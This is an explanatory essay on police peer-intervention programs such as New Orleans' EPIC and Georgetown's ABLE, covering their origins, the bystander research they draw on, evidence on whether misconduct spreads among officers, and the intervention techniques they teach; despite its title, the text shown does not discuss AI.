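# Police peer-intervention programs: whether they work and what AI developers could learn from them

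## What are police peer-intervention programs and where did they come from?

Police peer-intervention programs teach officers to stop a colleague, including one of higher rank, who is about to hurt someone or make a serious mistake. The two best known in the United States are EPIC (Ethical Policing Is Courageous), which the New Orleans Police Department created in 2015, and ABLE (Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement), a national project that Georgetown's law school has run since 2020. More than 400 agencies have joined ABLE. Jonathan Aronie and Christy Lopez, two lawyers who worked on both programs, begin their account of peer intervention with a killing in New Orleans.

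### The killing of Raymond Robair

On the morning of July 30, 2005, Melvin Williams, an officer since 1994, pulled up in a patrol car near Raymond Robair, a 48-year-old man, on Dumaine Street in the Treme neighborhood. His passenger was Matthew Dean Moore, a recruit he was training in the field. Moore threw Robair to the ground and got on top of him. Four residents later testified that Williams then kicked Robair in the torso, and witnesses also saw him swing a metal baton at Robair's legs and body. Robair did not resist. The officers drove him to Charity Hospital, where Williams told a nurse that they had found him under a bridge and that he had a history of drug use. Doctors treated him for an overdose and took more than an hour and a half to find the internal bleeding. Robair died the same day.

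A jury convicted both men in 2011. The judge sentenced Williams to 262 months in prison for beating Robair to death and obstructing justice, and Moore to 70 months for obstruction and lying to the FBI (Justice Department, *Two Former New Orleans Police Officers Sentenced in Connection with the Death of Raymond Robair*). Both appealed and lost in 2013 (Midpage's summary of the decision, *United States v. Matthew Moore*).

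Aronie and Lopez (2017) present Moore as a bystander in *Keeping Each Other Safe*. They say he was two months out of the academy (prosecutors wrote "several") and cite the judge's remark at sentencing that he was there for the beating and did nothing to stop it. But according to the trial evidence described in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Appellee*, Moore held Robair while Williams used the baton, so he took part as well as watched. The case still illustrates the situation the programs exist for, in which a new officer sees his own trainer commit a crime and says nothing, either on the street or at the hospital.

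Prosecutors charged Moore over the cover-up, but never for the beating or for failing to stop it. If he had stopped Williams before the first kick, there would have been no beating to cover up.

Aronie and Lopez, following the psychologist Ervin Staub, use "bystander" for any witness who can tell what is going on and could take some action. A passive bystander could act to prevent harm but doesn't. Active bystandership is the habit of stepping in when one sees harm coming and can do something about it. Peer intervention means using words, gestures or physical action to stop a colleague from causing harm or making a serious mistake. An officer might simply say "I'll handle this" to a partner who is losing his temper, or might physically pull him off a suspect.

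Moral courage is acting on a moral judgment despite expecting personal consequences, such as anger, exclusion or the loss of a job. For police officers, many of these consequences come from the code of silence, the unwritten rule that they do not report or openly oppose one another's misconduct.

### Stopping harm is not the same as reporting it

Departments have long told officers to report misconduct after it happens. Peer intervention asks them to step in earlier and stop a colleague. Aronie (2016) describes a case in *A Look at NOPD's Innovative and Career-Saving Peer Intervention Program*. A detained man shouted racial slurs at an officer for five minutes, and the officer got visibly angrier until he punched the man. Four other officers watched without telling their colleague to step back or leave the room, and none of them said afterwards that they ought to report the punch. All five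 officers lost their jobs. Aronie thinks one trained officer in the room could probably have saved all five careers, ideally by getting the angry officer out before he threw the punch.

Reporting would have come too late to help the man who was punched, and it would have meant exposing a colleague, which the code of silence forbids. An officer who steps in early can tell himself, with some truth, that he is doing the other officer a favor.

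The programs emphasize that intervening with a colleague is different from reporting one. Michael Harrison, then the New Orleans police superintendent, wrote alongside Aronie's article that EPIC was not a "tell on your partner" program. ABLE training likewise doesn't change what officers must report, according to Georgetown Law's *General Questions*. Some of this emphasis is plainly meant to win over suspicious officers, but the distinction is real, and it also limits what the programs can do. Peer intervention is of little use against an officer who is set on doing wrong. Aronie and Lopez accept that, and leave such officers to the ordinary discipline system.

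### Staub's course for California

The idea entered policing through Staub. As a small child in Hungary, he survived the Holocaust with the help of two people who intervened. He left at 18, after the Soviet army put down the revolution, and later became a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He studied why people help and why they stand by, in work that ranged from laboratory experiments to the history of genocide.

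After Los Angeles police officers beat Rodney King in 1991, a commission in California asked Staub for a way to get officers to restrain one another, but accounts differ on which commission it was. Georgetown Law's biography of Staub names the state commission that sets training standards for police. History News Network's *The Holocaust Survivor Hoping To Change American Police Culture*, an excerpt from an NBC News story, names the Christopher Commission, which investigated the Los Angeles department after the beating. Staub's message, he told The New York Times in 1993, was that officers who stay passive share responsibility for what their colleagues do.

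The standards commission recommended a course for every officer in the state, with elements of it included in all other police courses, from basic training to executive development. California then chose to run the course itself. According to the NBC story, the program did not take off. Even Georgetown is unclear on how much of the training officers received, so there is no basis for judging this first version.

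Other fields were trying similar things by then. In 1983 an American campaign against drunk driving began to address drivers' friends, who could take the keys, instead of the drivers themselves. Robert Besco, a retired airline pilot, examined 16 crashes in which junior crew members had noticed serious problems with the captain's flying, and in 1995 he proposed a four-step method for challenging a captain. Some hospitals have trained staff to speak up to doctors. Promoters of the police programs rely on these precedents, though Aronie and Lopez concede that police work differs from them in important ways. Events often move fast, and the person in danger is frequently someone the officers have just arrested and have little sympathy for.

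### New Orleans: the consent decree and EPIC

Federal pressure revived Staub's idea. After a long investigation of the New Orleans police, the US Justice Department and the city agreed on a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement that requires reforms. It was filed in court in 2012 and monitoring began in August 2013, so sources give both years. A handful of its 492 paragraphs dealt with peer intervention, which the department had to include in its use-of-force training and its courses for recruits and supervisors. Another clause brought mental health professionals into the use-of-force training to cover topics including how officers can stop a colleague from using excessive force. Aronie and Lopez call the agreement the first such decree to require training in how to prevent another officer's misconduct.

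Accounts of EPIC's beginning give 2014, 2015 or 2016, and there is a reason for each.

- **2014:** Mary Howell, a New Orleans civil rights lawyer and a friend of Staub's, brought her copy of the California training to Harrison and the department. ABLE's own history dates EPIC from this year.
- **2015:** The department set up a working group to write the course. Aronie and Lopez use this date, and so do Aronie and Yeung, in *Active Bystandership Can Be Taught and Learned*.
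- **2016:** The program was up and running. Aronie's article of that summer has officers creating EPIC "earlier this year", and Jacob Lundy, the officer in charge of it, reported that a third of the force had taken the training.

By the time Aronie and Lopez published in 2017, the share was above 70 percent.

Howell had long represented victims of police brutality and had watched New Orleans go through crisis, reform and relapse more than once. She compared the cycle to domestic violence, in which the offender brings flowers and candy, promises to fix things and then does it again.

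The working group included patrol officers, supervisors and commanders, as well as Staub, Howell, Aronie, a mental health professional and a community activist who called himself a very unlikely member of any police working group. Most of the officers were suspicious at first. They feared that EPIC was another way to discipline them or make them inform on each other, and that it existed only because of the decree. To address the fear of discipline, the group decided that EPIC would add no new obligations. It would teach intervention as a skill that officers could choose to use, like putting on a vest or applying handcuffs, and remind officers of their existing legal duties.

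Aronie and Lopez write that Staub finally convinced the group by telling them that people become more likely to step in simply from learning what active and passive bystanders are and what holds people back. That is a strong claim to base a program on, and the article cites no results from police officers to support it.

The decree is no longer in force. In January 2025, Judge Susie Morgan let the city begin a planned two-year wind-down, according to ABC News' *Judge says the New Orleans Police Department can begin the process of ending federal oversight*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order* (2025) granted a joint request from the city and the Justice Department to dissolve the decree on November 19, 2025, and kept the case open only until the monitor's bills are paid. Morgan found "substantial compliance", according to Axios' *Judge ends 12 years of federal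 oversight for NOPD* (2025), though *Federal Oversight of New Orleans Police Force Ends after 12 Years* (2025) reports that the work planned for the wind-down was incomplete.

No federal court now requires New Orleans to teach peer intervention. The department still takes part in ABLE, and the Office of the Consent Decree Monitor's *Final Report of the Consent Decree Monitor* (2025) urges it to carry peer intervention "beyond training modules into daily practice". That wording suggests the monitor thought the department had not yet fully done so.

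### ABLE

Only a handful of departments had followed New Orleans in using peer-intervention training when George Floyd was murdered in Minneapolis in May 2020 (Vasilogambros, *Training police to step in and prevent another George Floyd*, 2020). Three other officers were present and did not stop the killing, and demand for the training rose quickly. Within months, Georgetown's policing program and the law firm Sheppard Mullin, where Aronie is a partner, launched ABLE, which the Georgetown Voice describes as a pro bono project (*Georgetown Law School's ABLE Program provides intervention training to law enforcement agencies*, 2020). The first 34 agencies had places in the program by late September (Georgetown Law, *Police Departments Across Country Embrace Active Bystandership to Prevent Harm*, 2020).

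ABLE grew directly out of EPIC, with many of the same people, and New Orleans has since adopted the ABLE curriculum for its whole force. Georgetown Law's *ABLE Agencies* gives the latest count, from December 5, 2025, as 432 agencies, 3,169 certified instructors and more than 170,000 officers. The last figure covers officers who work at ABLE agencies, whether or not they have finished the course. It averages nearly 400 officers per agency, so large departments must account for much of the total.

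Smaller departments often join through statewide arrangements that share instructors. In California, Oklahoma and Utah, the partner is an insurance or risk pool for local governments. Police in Kingston, Ontario, Canada, joined in 2024. The project is still adding members, and Georgetown Law's *ABLE in the News* (2026) lists a June 2026 report that Denver's regional transit agency would adopt the program.

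### Who promotes the programs, and why

Supporters come to peer intervention for different reasons. Harrison spoke of officers' careers and of depression, alcoholism and suicide in the profession. Lundy, who held a post in the local police union while he ran EPIC, called it a "perfect win-win strategy" for officers and the public. Civil rights lawyers such as Howell support it to protect residents. Aronie and Lopez add that fewer incidents should mean fewer lawsuits and smaller payouts, which may help explain why insurance pools are interested. The think tank R Street (2019) stressed EPIC's premise that most officers want to do good but that fear of retaliation and isolation holds them back.

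A small group of people built the programs and wrote much of the early literature on them. Aronie is the clearest case. A federal court appointed him in 2013 to lead the team monitoring the New Orleans police, and while in that post he sat on the group that designed EPIC. He then recommended the program to police chiefs across the country in an article that disclosed his role as monitor. The Municipal's *ABLE Project provides tools for intervention and officer well-being* (2021) names him as a co-founder of ABLE, and he chairs its board of advisors, according to Georgetown Law's *History and Design* (2025). Lopez was a Justice Department lawyer working with Howell and others in New Orleans when the training arrived there. She now co-directs the Georgetown center that runs ABLE.

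They know the history better than anyone and may be right, but their verdict deserves less weight for these reasons. Their 2017 article declares no conflict of interest and concludes that EPIC "can work (and is working)". A few pages earlier, it explains why nobody could yet know that. Excessive force had fallen in New Orleans, but the department had also introduced new force policies, better training, a review board and body cameras over the same period. Georgetown's answer to how anyone knows that ABLE works has a similar gap. It cites decades of research on bystanders and successes in other fields, but for policing it relies on what New Orleans officers and commanders say about EPIC.

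## Why do officers stand by when a colleague does wrong?

Most American police officers already accept the principle behind peer intervention. Aronie and Lopez cite a national survey of more than 8,000 officers, published in 2017, in which 84 percent favored requiring officers to intervene when they believe a colleague is about to use unnecessary force. Officers risk nothing by agreeing with that in a survey. The bystander research that Georgetown relies on offers explanations for why people who hold such views still fail to intervene.

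Psychologists commonly describe five steps between witnessing harm and stopping it. A bystander has to notice what is happening, judge that it is wrong, take personal responsibility, know what to do and then do it. Someone who fails at any step stays passive. ABLE teaches a shorter version with three steps, Notice, Decide and Act. The ABLE Project's *2024 Reinforcement Module* (2024), a two-hour refresher course, organizes its review of the research around these three steps.

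### Noticing

In 1995, Boston police officers beat an undercover officer they had mistaken for a murder suspect. Another officer, Kenny Conley, ran past while chasing the real suspect and later denied seeing the beating. A jury convicted him of perjury and obstruction of justice, and he was sentenced to 34 months in prison, though a court later overturned the conviction on technical grounds.

In 2011, Christopher Chabris and colleagues tested whether Conley could have been telling the truth. According to the University of Illinois' *Study suggests police officer wrongfully convicted for missing the ‘obvious’*, each participant followed about 30 feet behind a runner on a college campus for three minutes and counted how often the runner touched his head. About 26 feet off the path, two students pretended to beat up a third, with kicks, punches and yelling. According to a summary in *Inattentional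 blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* (Simons and Schlosser, 2017), 65 percent of participants missed the fight at night and 44 percent missed it in daylight.

Counting used up much of the participants' attention. When they had nothing to count, 72 percent noticed the fight in daylight, according to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*. Far fewer noticed it when they had to keep separate counts for the runner's left and right hands. The experiment can't settle what Conley saw, but it makes his account believable. However, none of the participants who noticed the fight stopped running to help.

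Simons and Schlosser tested 100 police academy trainees and 75 experienced officers, who averaged 12 years on patrol, by sending them to deal with a driver who had run a stop sign. All of them believed it was an ordinary training exercise. A handgun lay in full view on the dashboard, but 58 percent of the trainees and 33 percent of the officers failed to see it. Whether the driver was polite or hostile made little difference.

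The ABLE Project argues that an officer absorbed in procedure may overlook a colleague's rising temper in the same way. If so, trainees would be the most likely to miss it, because they are still concentrating on getting the procedure right. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment tested whether people noticed a gun, not a colleague's temper. Failure to notice explains few of the worst cases. Moore saw what was happening, and so did the four officers who watched a colleague punch a detained man.

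### Deciding that something is wrong

The law allows officers to push, restrain and strike people in some circumstances, so a witness may have to judge whether a particular blow was excessive. People who are unsure tend to check how others are reacting. If everyone acts calm for fear of looking foolish, each person takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can keep a group from acting even when every member is privately alarmed.

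Something similar can happen across a department. In its 1994 report on corruption in the New York police, which Aronie and Lopez quote, the Mollen Commission said that most honest officers won't report serious corruption, even though they despise corrupt colleagues and silently hope to be rid of them. A new officer who never hears honest officers object could easily conclude that nobody minds.

Staub tested how much one person's reaction can change what another does. Each participant sat in a room with a confederate, someone secretly working for Staub, and the two heard sounds of distress from next door. When the confederate said that the noise might be another experiment and had nothing to do with them, about 25 percent of participants helped, by Aronie and Lopez's account. Every participant acted when she said that it sounded bad, that she would fetch the person in charge and that the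 participant should go next door to check. The ABLE Project describes a third version, in which she said only that there was a problem and they should do something, and the rate of helping fell between the other two.

Aronie and Lopez give these percentages without the number of participants, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on the 100 percent. The most effective script also combined several changes: the confederate named the problem, gave the participant a specific job and then left, making the participant the only person who could check. The experiment is good evidence that bystanders influence one another, but it can't show which of those changes mattered most.

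A victim's behavior can also reduce the doubt. The ABLE refresher cites a 2020 study by Jaclyn Jensen and Jana Raver, who asked more than 3,400 people about scenarios of rudeness at work. People were more likely to say they would intervene if the victim was visibly upset or asked for help. Police may get less guidance from such signals, because people under arrest often shout and protest whether or not the force is lawful, and officers may learn to ignore them.

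### Taking responsibility

An officer can see a beating, know that it is wrong and still leave it to somebody else to stop it. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) provides the classic evidence for this behavior. The paper begins with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. A newspaper had reported that 38 neighbors watched without calling the police, a claim that later research found to be exaggerated. Darley and Latané suspected that each witness was less likely to help because there were others, whereas commentators had blamed apathy and city life.

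They recruited 72 students at New York University and put each one alone in a small room, supposedly to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out what anyone else was doing. The main comparison was among 52 women who believed different numbers of other people were listening.

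| Other bystanders the participant believed were listening | Participants | Sought help before the seizure ended | Average time to seek help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups were small. The 85 percent was 11 people out of 13 and the 31 percent was 4 out of 13, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Everyone who believed she was the only listener went for help within three minutes, and nobody in any group went after that.

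Darley and Latané explain the result by diffusion of responsibility. Witnesses in a group share the duty to help and the blame for failing to, which a lone witness bears in full, and each can suppose that someone else is already dealing with it. Pluralistic ignorance could not have produced the result, because participants could neither see nor hear one another's reactions.

Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still torn between the fear of failing someone in distress and the fear of making fools of themselves. Personality measures, including authoritarianism and acceptance of social responsibility, did not predict who would help. Participants in the larger groups also said that the presence of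 others had made no difference to them. That is a reason for caution about the 84 percent in the police survey, since people can be sincerely wrong about what they would do.

The ABLE refresher also cites a 2014 brain-imaging experiment by Ruud Hortensius and Beatrice de Gelder. Participants watched a simulated emergency in which an elderly woman fainted. The more onlookers there were, the less activity there was in a brain area involved in preparing to act. The ABLE Project presents this as evidence that something unconscious inhibits people from acting. That may be right, but the researchers measured brain activity and did not observe whether anyone helped.

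The victim needs at least one bystander to help. If each of *n* bystanders independently helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Darley and Latané used this formula to calculate the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure. That chance is 85 percent with one bystander who helps 85 percent of the time, and about 84 percent with five bystanders who each help 31 percent of the time.

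But the larger group was much slower to help. Within 45 seconds, the victim had about an even chance of getting help from a single bystander and no chance from a group of five. A beating can take less time than that. Officers at a scene also don't decide independently, because they can see each other and may all be following the same sergeant's lead.

### Knowing what to do, and doing it

After the seizure experiment, 18 of 65 students reported thinking "I didn't know what to do", although they only had to leave the room and tell someone. Stopping an armed colleague in the middle of an arrest is far harder. Aronie and Lopez cite a study of police suicide in which colleagues felt unprepared to step in even with coworkers they believed to be impaired. Not knowing how to step in is the obstacle that a course can most obviously address, because it is a lack of skill.

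Training may also help people recognize the other obstacles. Darley and Latané ended their article by suggesting that people who understand what makes them hesitate may be better at overcoming it, though their 1968 experiment did not test that idea. Staub told the suspicious officers in New Orleans something similar.

The final step takes moral courage, and it takes more when the person has more to lose. An officer who stops a partner may suffer for it for years, while a student who raised a false alarm risked a few minutes of embarrassment.

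### What police work adds

Laboratory experiments with staged emergencies may understate how often people intervene. Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of real conflicts in public places and found that someone usually does. If strangers tend to step in, ordinary bystander psychology can't be the whole reason a group of officers would watch a colleague beat somebody. Unlike a stranger, who can walk away afterwards, an officer who intervenes has to work the next shift with the person they stopped.

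The footage also suggests that officers may intervene more often than the public knows. When one officer takes over from another who is losing his temper, there is often no injury, complaint or video. The famous cases are those in which nobody acted or somebody acted too late, so they are a poor guide to how officers usually behave.

Aronie and Lopez describe several pressures that are unusually strong in policing. Officers work long hours and face danger together, and they take abuse from the public as a group. Many come to think of themselves as officers first. Michael Quinn, a former training sergeant in Minneapolis, compared publicly confronting a fellow officer to "testifying against your spouse". Officers also depend on each other for physical safety, and a colleague they embarrass may later be the one who has to answer their call for backup.

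This makes exclusion a more serious threat than it would be in an office. Aronie and Lopez consider the fear of exclusion rational, given how often officers have retaliated against colleagues who spoke up. They add that the fear may be worse for women and minority officers, who may already feel like outsiders or feel pressure to prove their loyalty.

Rank makes intervening harder still. A recruit depends on a training officer to learn the job, and contradicting that officer in front of a suspect goes against the habits the academy has just taught. Some officers without high rank have just as much influence because others look up to them.

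The ABLE refresher illustrates people's tendency to obey authority with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In 2006, the psychologist Jerry Burger partially repeated the experiment and found that 70 percent of participants were willing to go on past 150 volts, the point at which the supposed victim demanded to be let out. But in one of Milgram's variations, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, one at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only 10 percent of the real participants went on to the maximum of 450. Seeing peers openly refuse can evidently lead people to disobey authority. On patrol, though, only one other officer may be present, and that officer would have to refuse first.

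Officers also have little time to think in foot chases, car pursuits and struggles during arrests, which are among the situations most likely to end in misconduct. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for not stepping in when anger builds for five minutes, as it did before the detained man was punched.

Finally, officers often have little sympathy for the person in danger, and standing by can reduce it further. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and Staub found that people who do nothing often protect themselves by deciding that the victim is different, is bad or deserves it. An officer who has stood by once may then find it easier to do so again.

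All of these explanations are plausible, and some are well documented. But Aronie and Lopez do not estimate how much each pressure matters, so it is hard for a department to know which one to address first.

### Does misconduct spread between officers?

Staub also claims that people who do harm take others' silence as acceptance or even approval and become more likely to do it again. If so, misconduct should spread among officers who work together. *The Network Structure of Police* (Wood, 2019) lists the familiar alternative, that a few "bad apples" are responsible, as one of the two general theories of police misconduct.

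Evidence from Chicago suggests that excessive force can spread among officers who work together. *Network Exposure and Excessive Use of Force* (Ouellet and colleagues, 2019) examined formal complaints from 2007 through 2015. It found that officers who had worked with colleagues accused of excessive force were more likely to face similar complaints later, according to Pacific Standard's *Abusive Behavior May Be Contagious Among Police*. Andrew Papachristos, the senior author, suggested taking officers named in such complaints off the street until their departments had dealt with the behavior.

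Findings like this are hard to interpret because officers do not end up together at random. Aggressive officers may seek each other out, and partners share neighborhoods, shifts and supervisors, any of which could lead to complaints against both. Complaints are also only accusations, and many acts of misconduct never lead to one.

Research on London's Metropolitan Police dealt with the problem more directly. It covered about 35,000 officers and staff from 2011 to 2014 and used moves between groups of colleagues, which change an officer's peers for reasons that have less to do with that officer's own conduct. A 10 percent rise in the peers' earlier misconduct led to an 8 percent rise in the officer's own later misconduct. Departments often move accused officers elsewhere, and according to PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion*, the result implies that this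 could spread misconduct.

By contrast, in *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?*, Simpson and Kirk (2022) found no evidence in Dallas of a link between an officer's misconduct and routine contact with colleagues who had misbehaved before. They used 1,165,136 emergency calls, answered by 3,475 officers in 2013 and 2014, to reconstruct who had worked with whom each day. The null result is unlikely to be due to a shortage of calls.

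The results may be compatible, because the studies measured different relationships. Simpson and Kirk counted how often two officers answered calls together on a given day, while the London research looked at the groups in which people worked. Answering the same call is a much weaker tie than belonging to the same team for a year or learning the job from a particular training officer, and Simpson and Kirk point out that the results probably depend on which kind of relationship a researcher measures. But the cities, years and records also differed, so the strength of the tie is only one possible explanation.

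*Do Peers Matter in the Police Academy?* (Rivera, 2025), a study of Chicago's police academy, fits the idea that longer contact matters. Recruits whose classes had more women and older people went on to make fewer low-level arrests. A lottery made the mix of recruits in each class partly random, which largely removes the problem of officers choosing similar company. Low-level arrests are not misconduct, but this is good evidence that the people an officer trains with can shape how that officer works later.

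Peer intervention can be worthwhile even if misconduct is not contagious, since stopping a punch spares the person who would have been hit. If misconduct does spread, each successful intervention may also prevent later harm. Complaints, dispatch logs and arrest records can't show whether anyone tried to stop a colleague, so the London effect could come from imitation, from shared attitudes or, as Staub would expect, from officers watching and saying nothing.

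## What does the training teach officers to do?

EPIC and ABLE each begin with an eight-hour course. Baltimore Police Department's *Introduction to Ethical Policing Is Courageous (EPIC)* (2020) gives the fullest account of the training day. It is a lesson plan, adapted from New Orleans, that scripts much of what the instructors say. Georgetown Law's *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement* (2021), a 122-slide deck, covers the ABLE version. The two courses share most of their content, but ABLE adds a more explicit method for raising the pressure on a colleague who won't stop.

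### The eight-hour day

A Baltimore class has 36 officers of all ranks. New Orleans also mixed the ranks. Lundy explains in *EPIC training is about officers helping officers* that this let everyone see they were all getting the same training.

The training day in Baltimore starts with the killing of George Floyd and the beating of Rodney King, and then turns to local body-camera footage. An officer is arguing with a young man who is goading him, and the officer is too worked up to hear his lieutenant tell him to calm down. A sergeant puts a hand on his shoulder. The officer backs away with his hands in the air and lets others take over. Instructors use the clip to show that an intervention can be small.

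Several exercises then cover the psychology of bystanders. Officers vote on statements such as "I feel confident intervening in a situation that I find unethical". Each officer matches cards naming obstacles to intervening, such as diffusion of responsibility, with cards describing them. The class watches a man notice a pickpocket and do nothing, and officers hold up the cards that might explain why he didn't act. They do the same for the officers who stood by while George Floyd died.

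ABLE instructors teach much of this through a quiz in which officers guess each experiment's result before seeing it. In one study by Darley and Batson, seminary students on their way to record a talk passed a person in distress. Of those in little hurry, 63 percent stopped to help, compared with 10 percent of those in a great hurry.

Baltimore's course then becomes more practical, with officers watching clips of real interventions. In one, an officer keeps telling a colleague to stop hurting a man under arrest, stands between them and tries to pull the colleague away, but takes some time to separate them. The instructors conclude that he should have separated them firmly and at once.

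A long session on health follows. Instructors ask officers to raise their hands if they have known a colleague who exploded with anger from fatigue, suffered from depression or addiction, or died by suicide. Officers act out a scene in which a recently divorced colleague is drunk in a bar with his gun showing on his hip. They also learn a six-step script for difficult conversations: state the concern, describe what you saw, explain your reaction, let the other person respond, suggest specific help, and offer support.

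Other scenarios involve petty misconduct. One officer backs a patrol car into a pole, and his senior partner tells him not to bother reporting the dent. Another drives the wrong way down a one-way street because his partner wants pizza. These look trivial next to Floyd's death, but the instructors argue that serious scandals often start small.

In the last part of the day, each small group prepares a scene and performs it for the class. In one scene, a supervisor questions whether his officers really heard a suspect ask for a lawyer. In another, an officer keeps following a car after his commander has called off the chase. Whoever plays the officer at fault may choose to resist.

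The lesson plan describes all this as building "muscle memory", but the schedule allows little repetition. Each group performs one scene at the end, so many officers will act out an intervention only once or twice, and some may only watch. ABLE has four rounds of role play, and its agencies hold a yearly refresher. Georgetown Law's *An Update on the Science* (2024), the guide to that year's two-hour refresher, sets aside 30 minutes for role plays and closing remarks. This is not much practice for something officers may have to do under great stress. In *Growing Movement Teaches Cops To Confront Misconduct* (Knezevich, 2023), Ray Kelly, a Baltimore community organizer, supports the idea but says officers might find it tough to follow through on the job.

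### Distract, delegate or be direct

ABLE instructors teach that the earlier an officer steps in, the easier it is and the less harm anyone suffers. Officers learn to watch for signs of stress in their colleagues and themselves, and to take one slow breath before deciding what to do.

Georgetown Law's *Deep Dive* (2025), a newer set of refresher slides, focuses on that decision. Officers ask themselves when a colleague's behavior crosses from "not how I'd do it" to "not how it should be done". They should act immediately if harm is imminent and it is safe to step in. If the matter is less urgent, they can wait for a private moment or find someone better placed to raise it.

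ABLE then teaches three approaches, which it calls the three Ds. One is to distract a colleague by giving him a reason to turn away, such as a request to call the sergeant or help with something else. This avoids criticizing him, so it suits a colleague who would be embarrassed in front of a suspect.

To delegate, an officer brings in an ally or hands the intervention to someone the colleague is more likely to listen to. Georgetown advises giving the ally a specific task, because the ally may be hesitating too. This advice draws on Staub's experiment with the sounds of distress, in which participants were most likely to help when the confederate gave them a task.

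In a direct intervention, an officer openly addresses a colleague's behavior. The officer might name the problem, tell the colleague to step back, put a hand on his shoulder, or tap a body camera as a reminder that it is recording.

### PACT

PACT gives officers four increasingly firm ways to be direct. Georgetown adapted it from PACE, a script Besco wrote for airline copilots. The 2021 slides still illustrate every step with a copilot trying to stop a captain from flying between two storms, but the newer slides include wording for police.

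| Step | When an officer uses it | Sample words or action |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | There is time for a question or a quick conversation | "Hey, is that in policy?" |
| Alert | The colleague brushes off a question, or the problem is more serious | "This approach is escalating the situation when we really don't need to." |
| Challenge | The colleague needs to grasp the consequences quickly | "Change your position before he gets hurt; don't make me move you." |
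| Take action | Words have failed, or there is no time for them | Step in physically, remove the colleague or correct the dangerous mistake |

A probe lets the colleague explain or quietly change what he is doing. His answer can also show that the officer who asked had misread the situation. An alert states the problem directly, so the colleague can no longer treat the concern as a casual question. In a challenge, the officer also warns him what will happen if he continues and, if time allows, gives him a last chance to stop on his own.

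In its newer slides, Georgetown Law describes PACT as "not a step-by-step process" and tells officers to choose a step according to how urgent and severe the situation is. An officer who starts with a polite question while a colleague is choking someone has used the method badly. The 2021 slides presented PACT as an "Intervention Escalation Model", which suggests taking the steps in order.

Baltimore's instructors teach officers to use force against a colleague only as a last resort, after looks, words, a light touch and help from others have failed. But when a colleague uses excessive force, Lundy says, officers "cannot be subtle" and it is their job to restrain him. Lundy also teaches that an officer may have to take an angry colleague back to the station and keep him off the street until he calms down. The New Orleans Police Department's *EPIC Ethical Policing Is Courageous* gives an example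 from Sergeant Terrence Wilson, who saw a deputy from another agency kick a suspect and told him, "Stop and back away. We don't do that here!"

### Learning to be stopped

Whether an intervention works usually depends on how the officer receiving it responds, so both courses also train officers to accept one. In the Baltimore Police Department's closing pledge, officers promise to accept peer intervention as well as to step in when needed. This applies regardless of rank. If a colleague steps in because he has misread the situation, the officer should still take it as an attempt to help. That makes intervening a little less frightening for someone who isn't sure he is right.

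After each ABLE role play, instructors ask the officer who was stopped how it felt and what made it easier to accept. Officers can then tell their real partners what would work on them. In one Baltimore scenario, about an illegal car search, officers are asked whether partners could set boundaries and agree on signals before they go out on patrol. An angry officer can't easily judge whether his partner is right, but if they have already agreed on a signal, he only has to respond to it as he promised.

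New Orleans officers use the radio code "10-12", which officially means "be discreet". According to Lundy, it can mean anything from "calm down" to "stop right now!", depending on the tone. He argues that a code gets through to a highly stressed officer better than plain language, but offers no evidence. ABLE suggests that each agency choose a reminder word, and one of Georgetown Law's examples is "Hey partner, ABLE."

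Because only officers understand the code, a colleague can back down more easily, but the person under arrest may never learn that somebody stepped in for him. Lundy likes the code partly because the public won't know that an intervention is happening, whereas Aronie and Lopez hoped that videos of officers restraining one another would improve the public's view of the police.

Senior officers can also give junior officers permission in advance to challenge them. Officers who complete the EPIC course receive a pin, and most in New Orleans chose to wear it, according to The Philadelphia Citizen's *Ethical Policing*. Paul Noel, then third in the department's chain of command, said that his pin "gives permission to a brand new recruit in advance to call me out". As a 20-year-old rookie, he had served with Vietnam veterans and knew how much courage it took to tell them they were doing something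 wrong.

The pin helps with the problem of rank because a recruit no longer has to guess whether a commander would tolerate being corrected. But a commander who wears one can still lose his temper when a recruit corrects him. Georgetown Law's 2024 guide also asks officers, especially supervisors, to tell colleagues explicitly that they may intervene. It adds that a supervisor's permission is powerful only if he accepts interventions and supports the people who make them.

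### Loyalty, mistakes and officer health

Instructors try to redirect officers' loyalty to one another rather than attack it. Early in the ABLE course, they ask what officers do when a colleague calls for backup, even one they don't know or don't like. The answer on the course slide is "You go!" Instructors then say that officers have the same duty to a colleague who is about to do harm. On this view, a loyal officer tells a colleague what he needs to hear, even when it is unwelcome.

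For *Program aims to stop police misconduct*, Lane (2017) watched instructors tell an EPIC class in New Orleans that officers, who train constantly to protect each other from violence, should also learn to protect each other's careers. They said that in 2008 about 140 American officers died in the line of duty, about as many took their own lives, and about 1,500 lost their jobs or left under investigation. By those figures, an officer was roughly ten times as likely to leave the job that way as to die on duty. Lundy called covering up for a colleague "misguided loyalty".

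ABLE's stated aims are to prevent misconduct, reduce mistakes and promote officers' health and wellness. Baltimore's instructors go further and introduce EPIC as "fundamentally" a wellness and safety program. There are practical reasons to cover a beating, a careless search and a colleague's depression in the same training.

Officers who believe they never use excessive force see no need for a course about it. Aronie and Lopez write that the New Orleans working group therefore built its training around a situation every officer would recognize, a traffic stop in which a visibly frustrated officer walks up to the driver. Officers learn to spot a partner's frustration and take over without offending him. Instructors then apply the same skills to rarer and more serious cases.

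Poor health can also lead to misconduct. Baltimore's lesson plan cites a study of nearly 5,000 officers in which 34 percent reported uncontrolled anger toward a member of the public because of fatigue. A colleague who notices the exhaustion could deal with it days before anyone gets hurt. An officer who has practiced asking a tired partner whether he is all right may also find it easier to speak up when that partner is about to hit someone.

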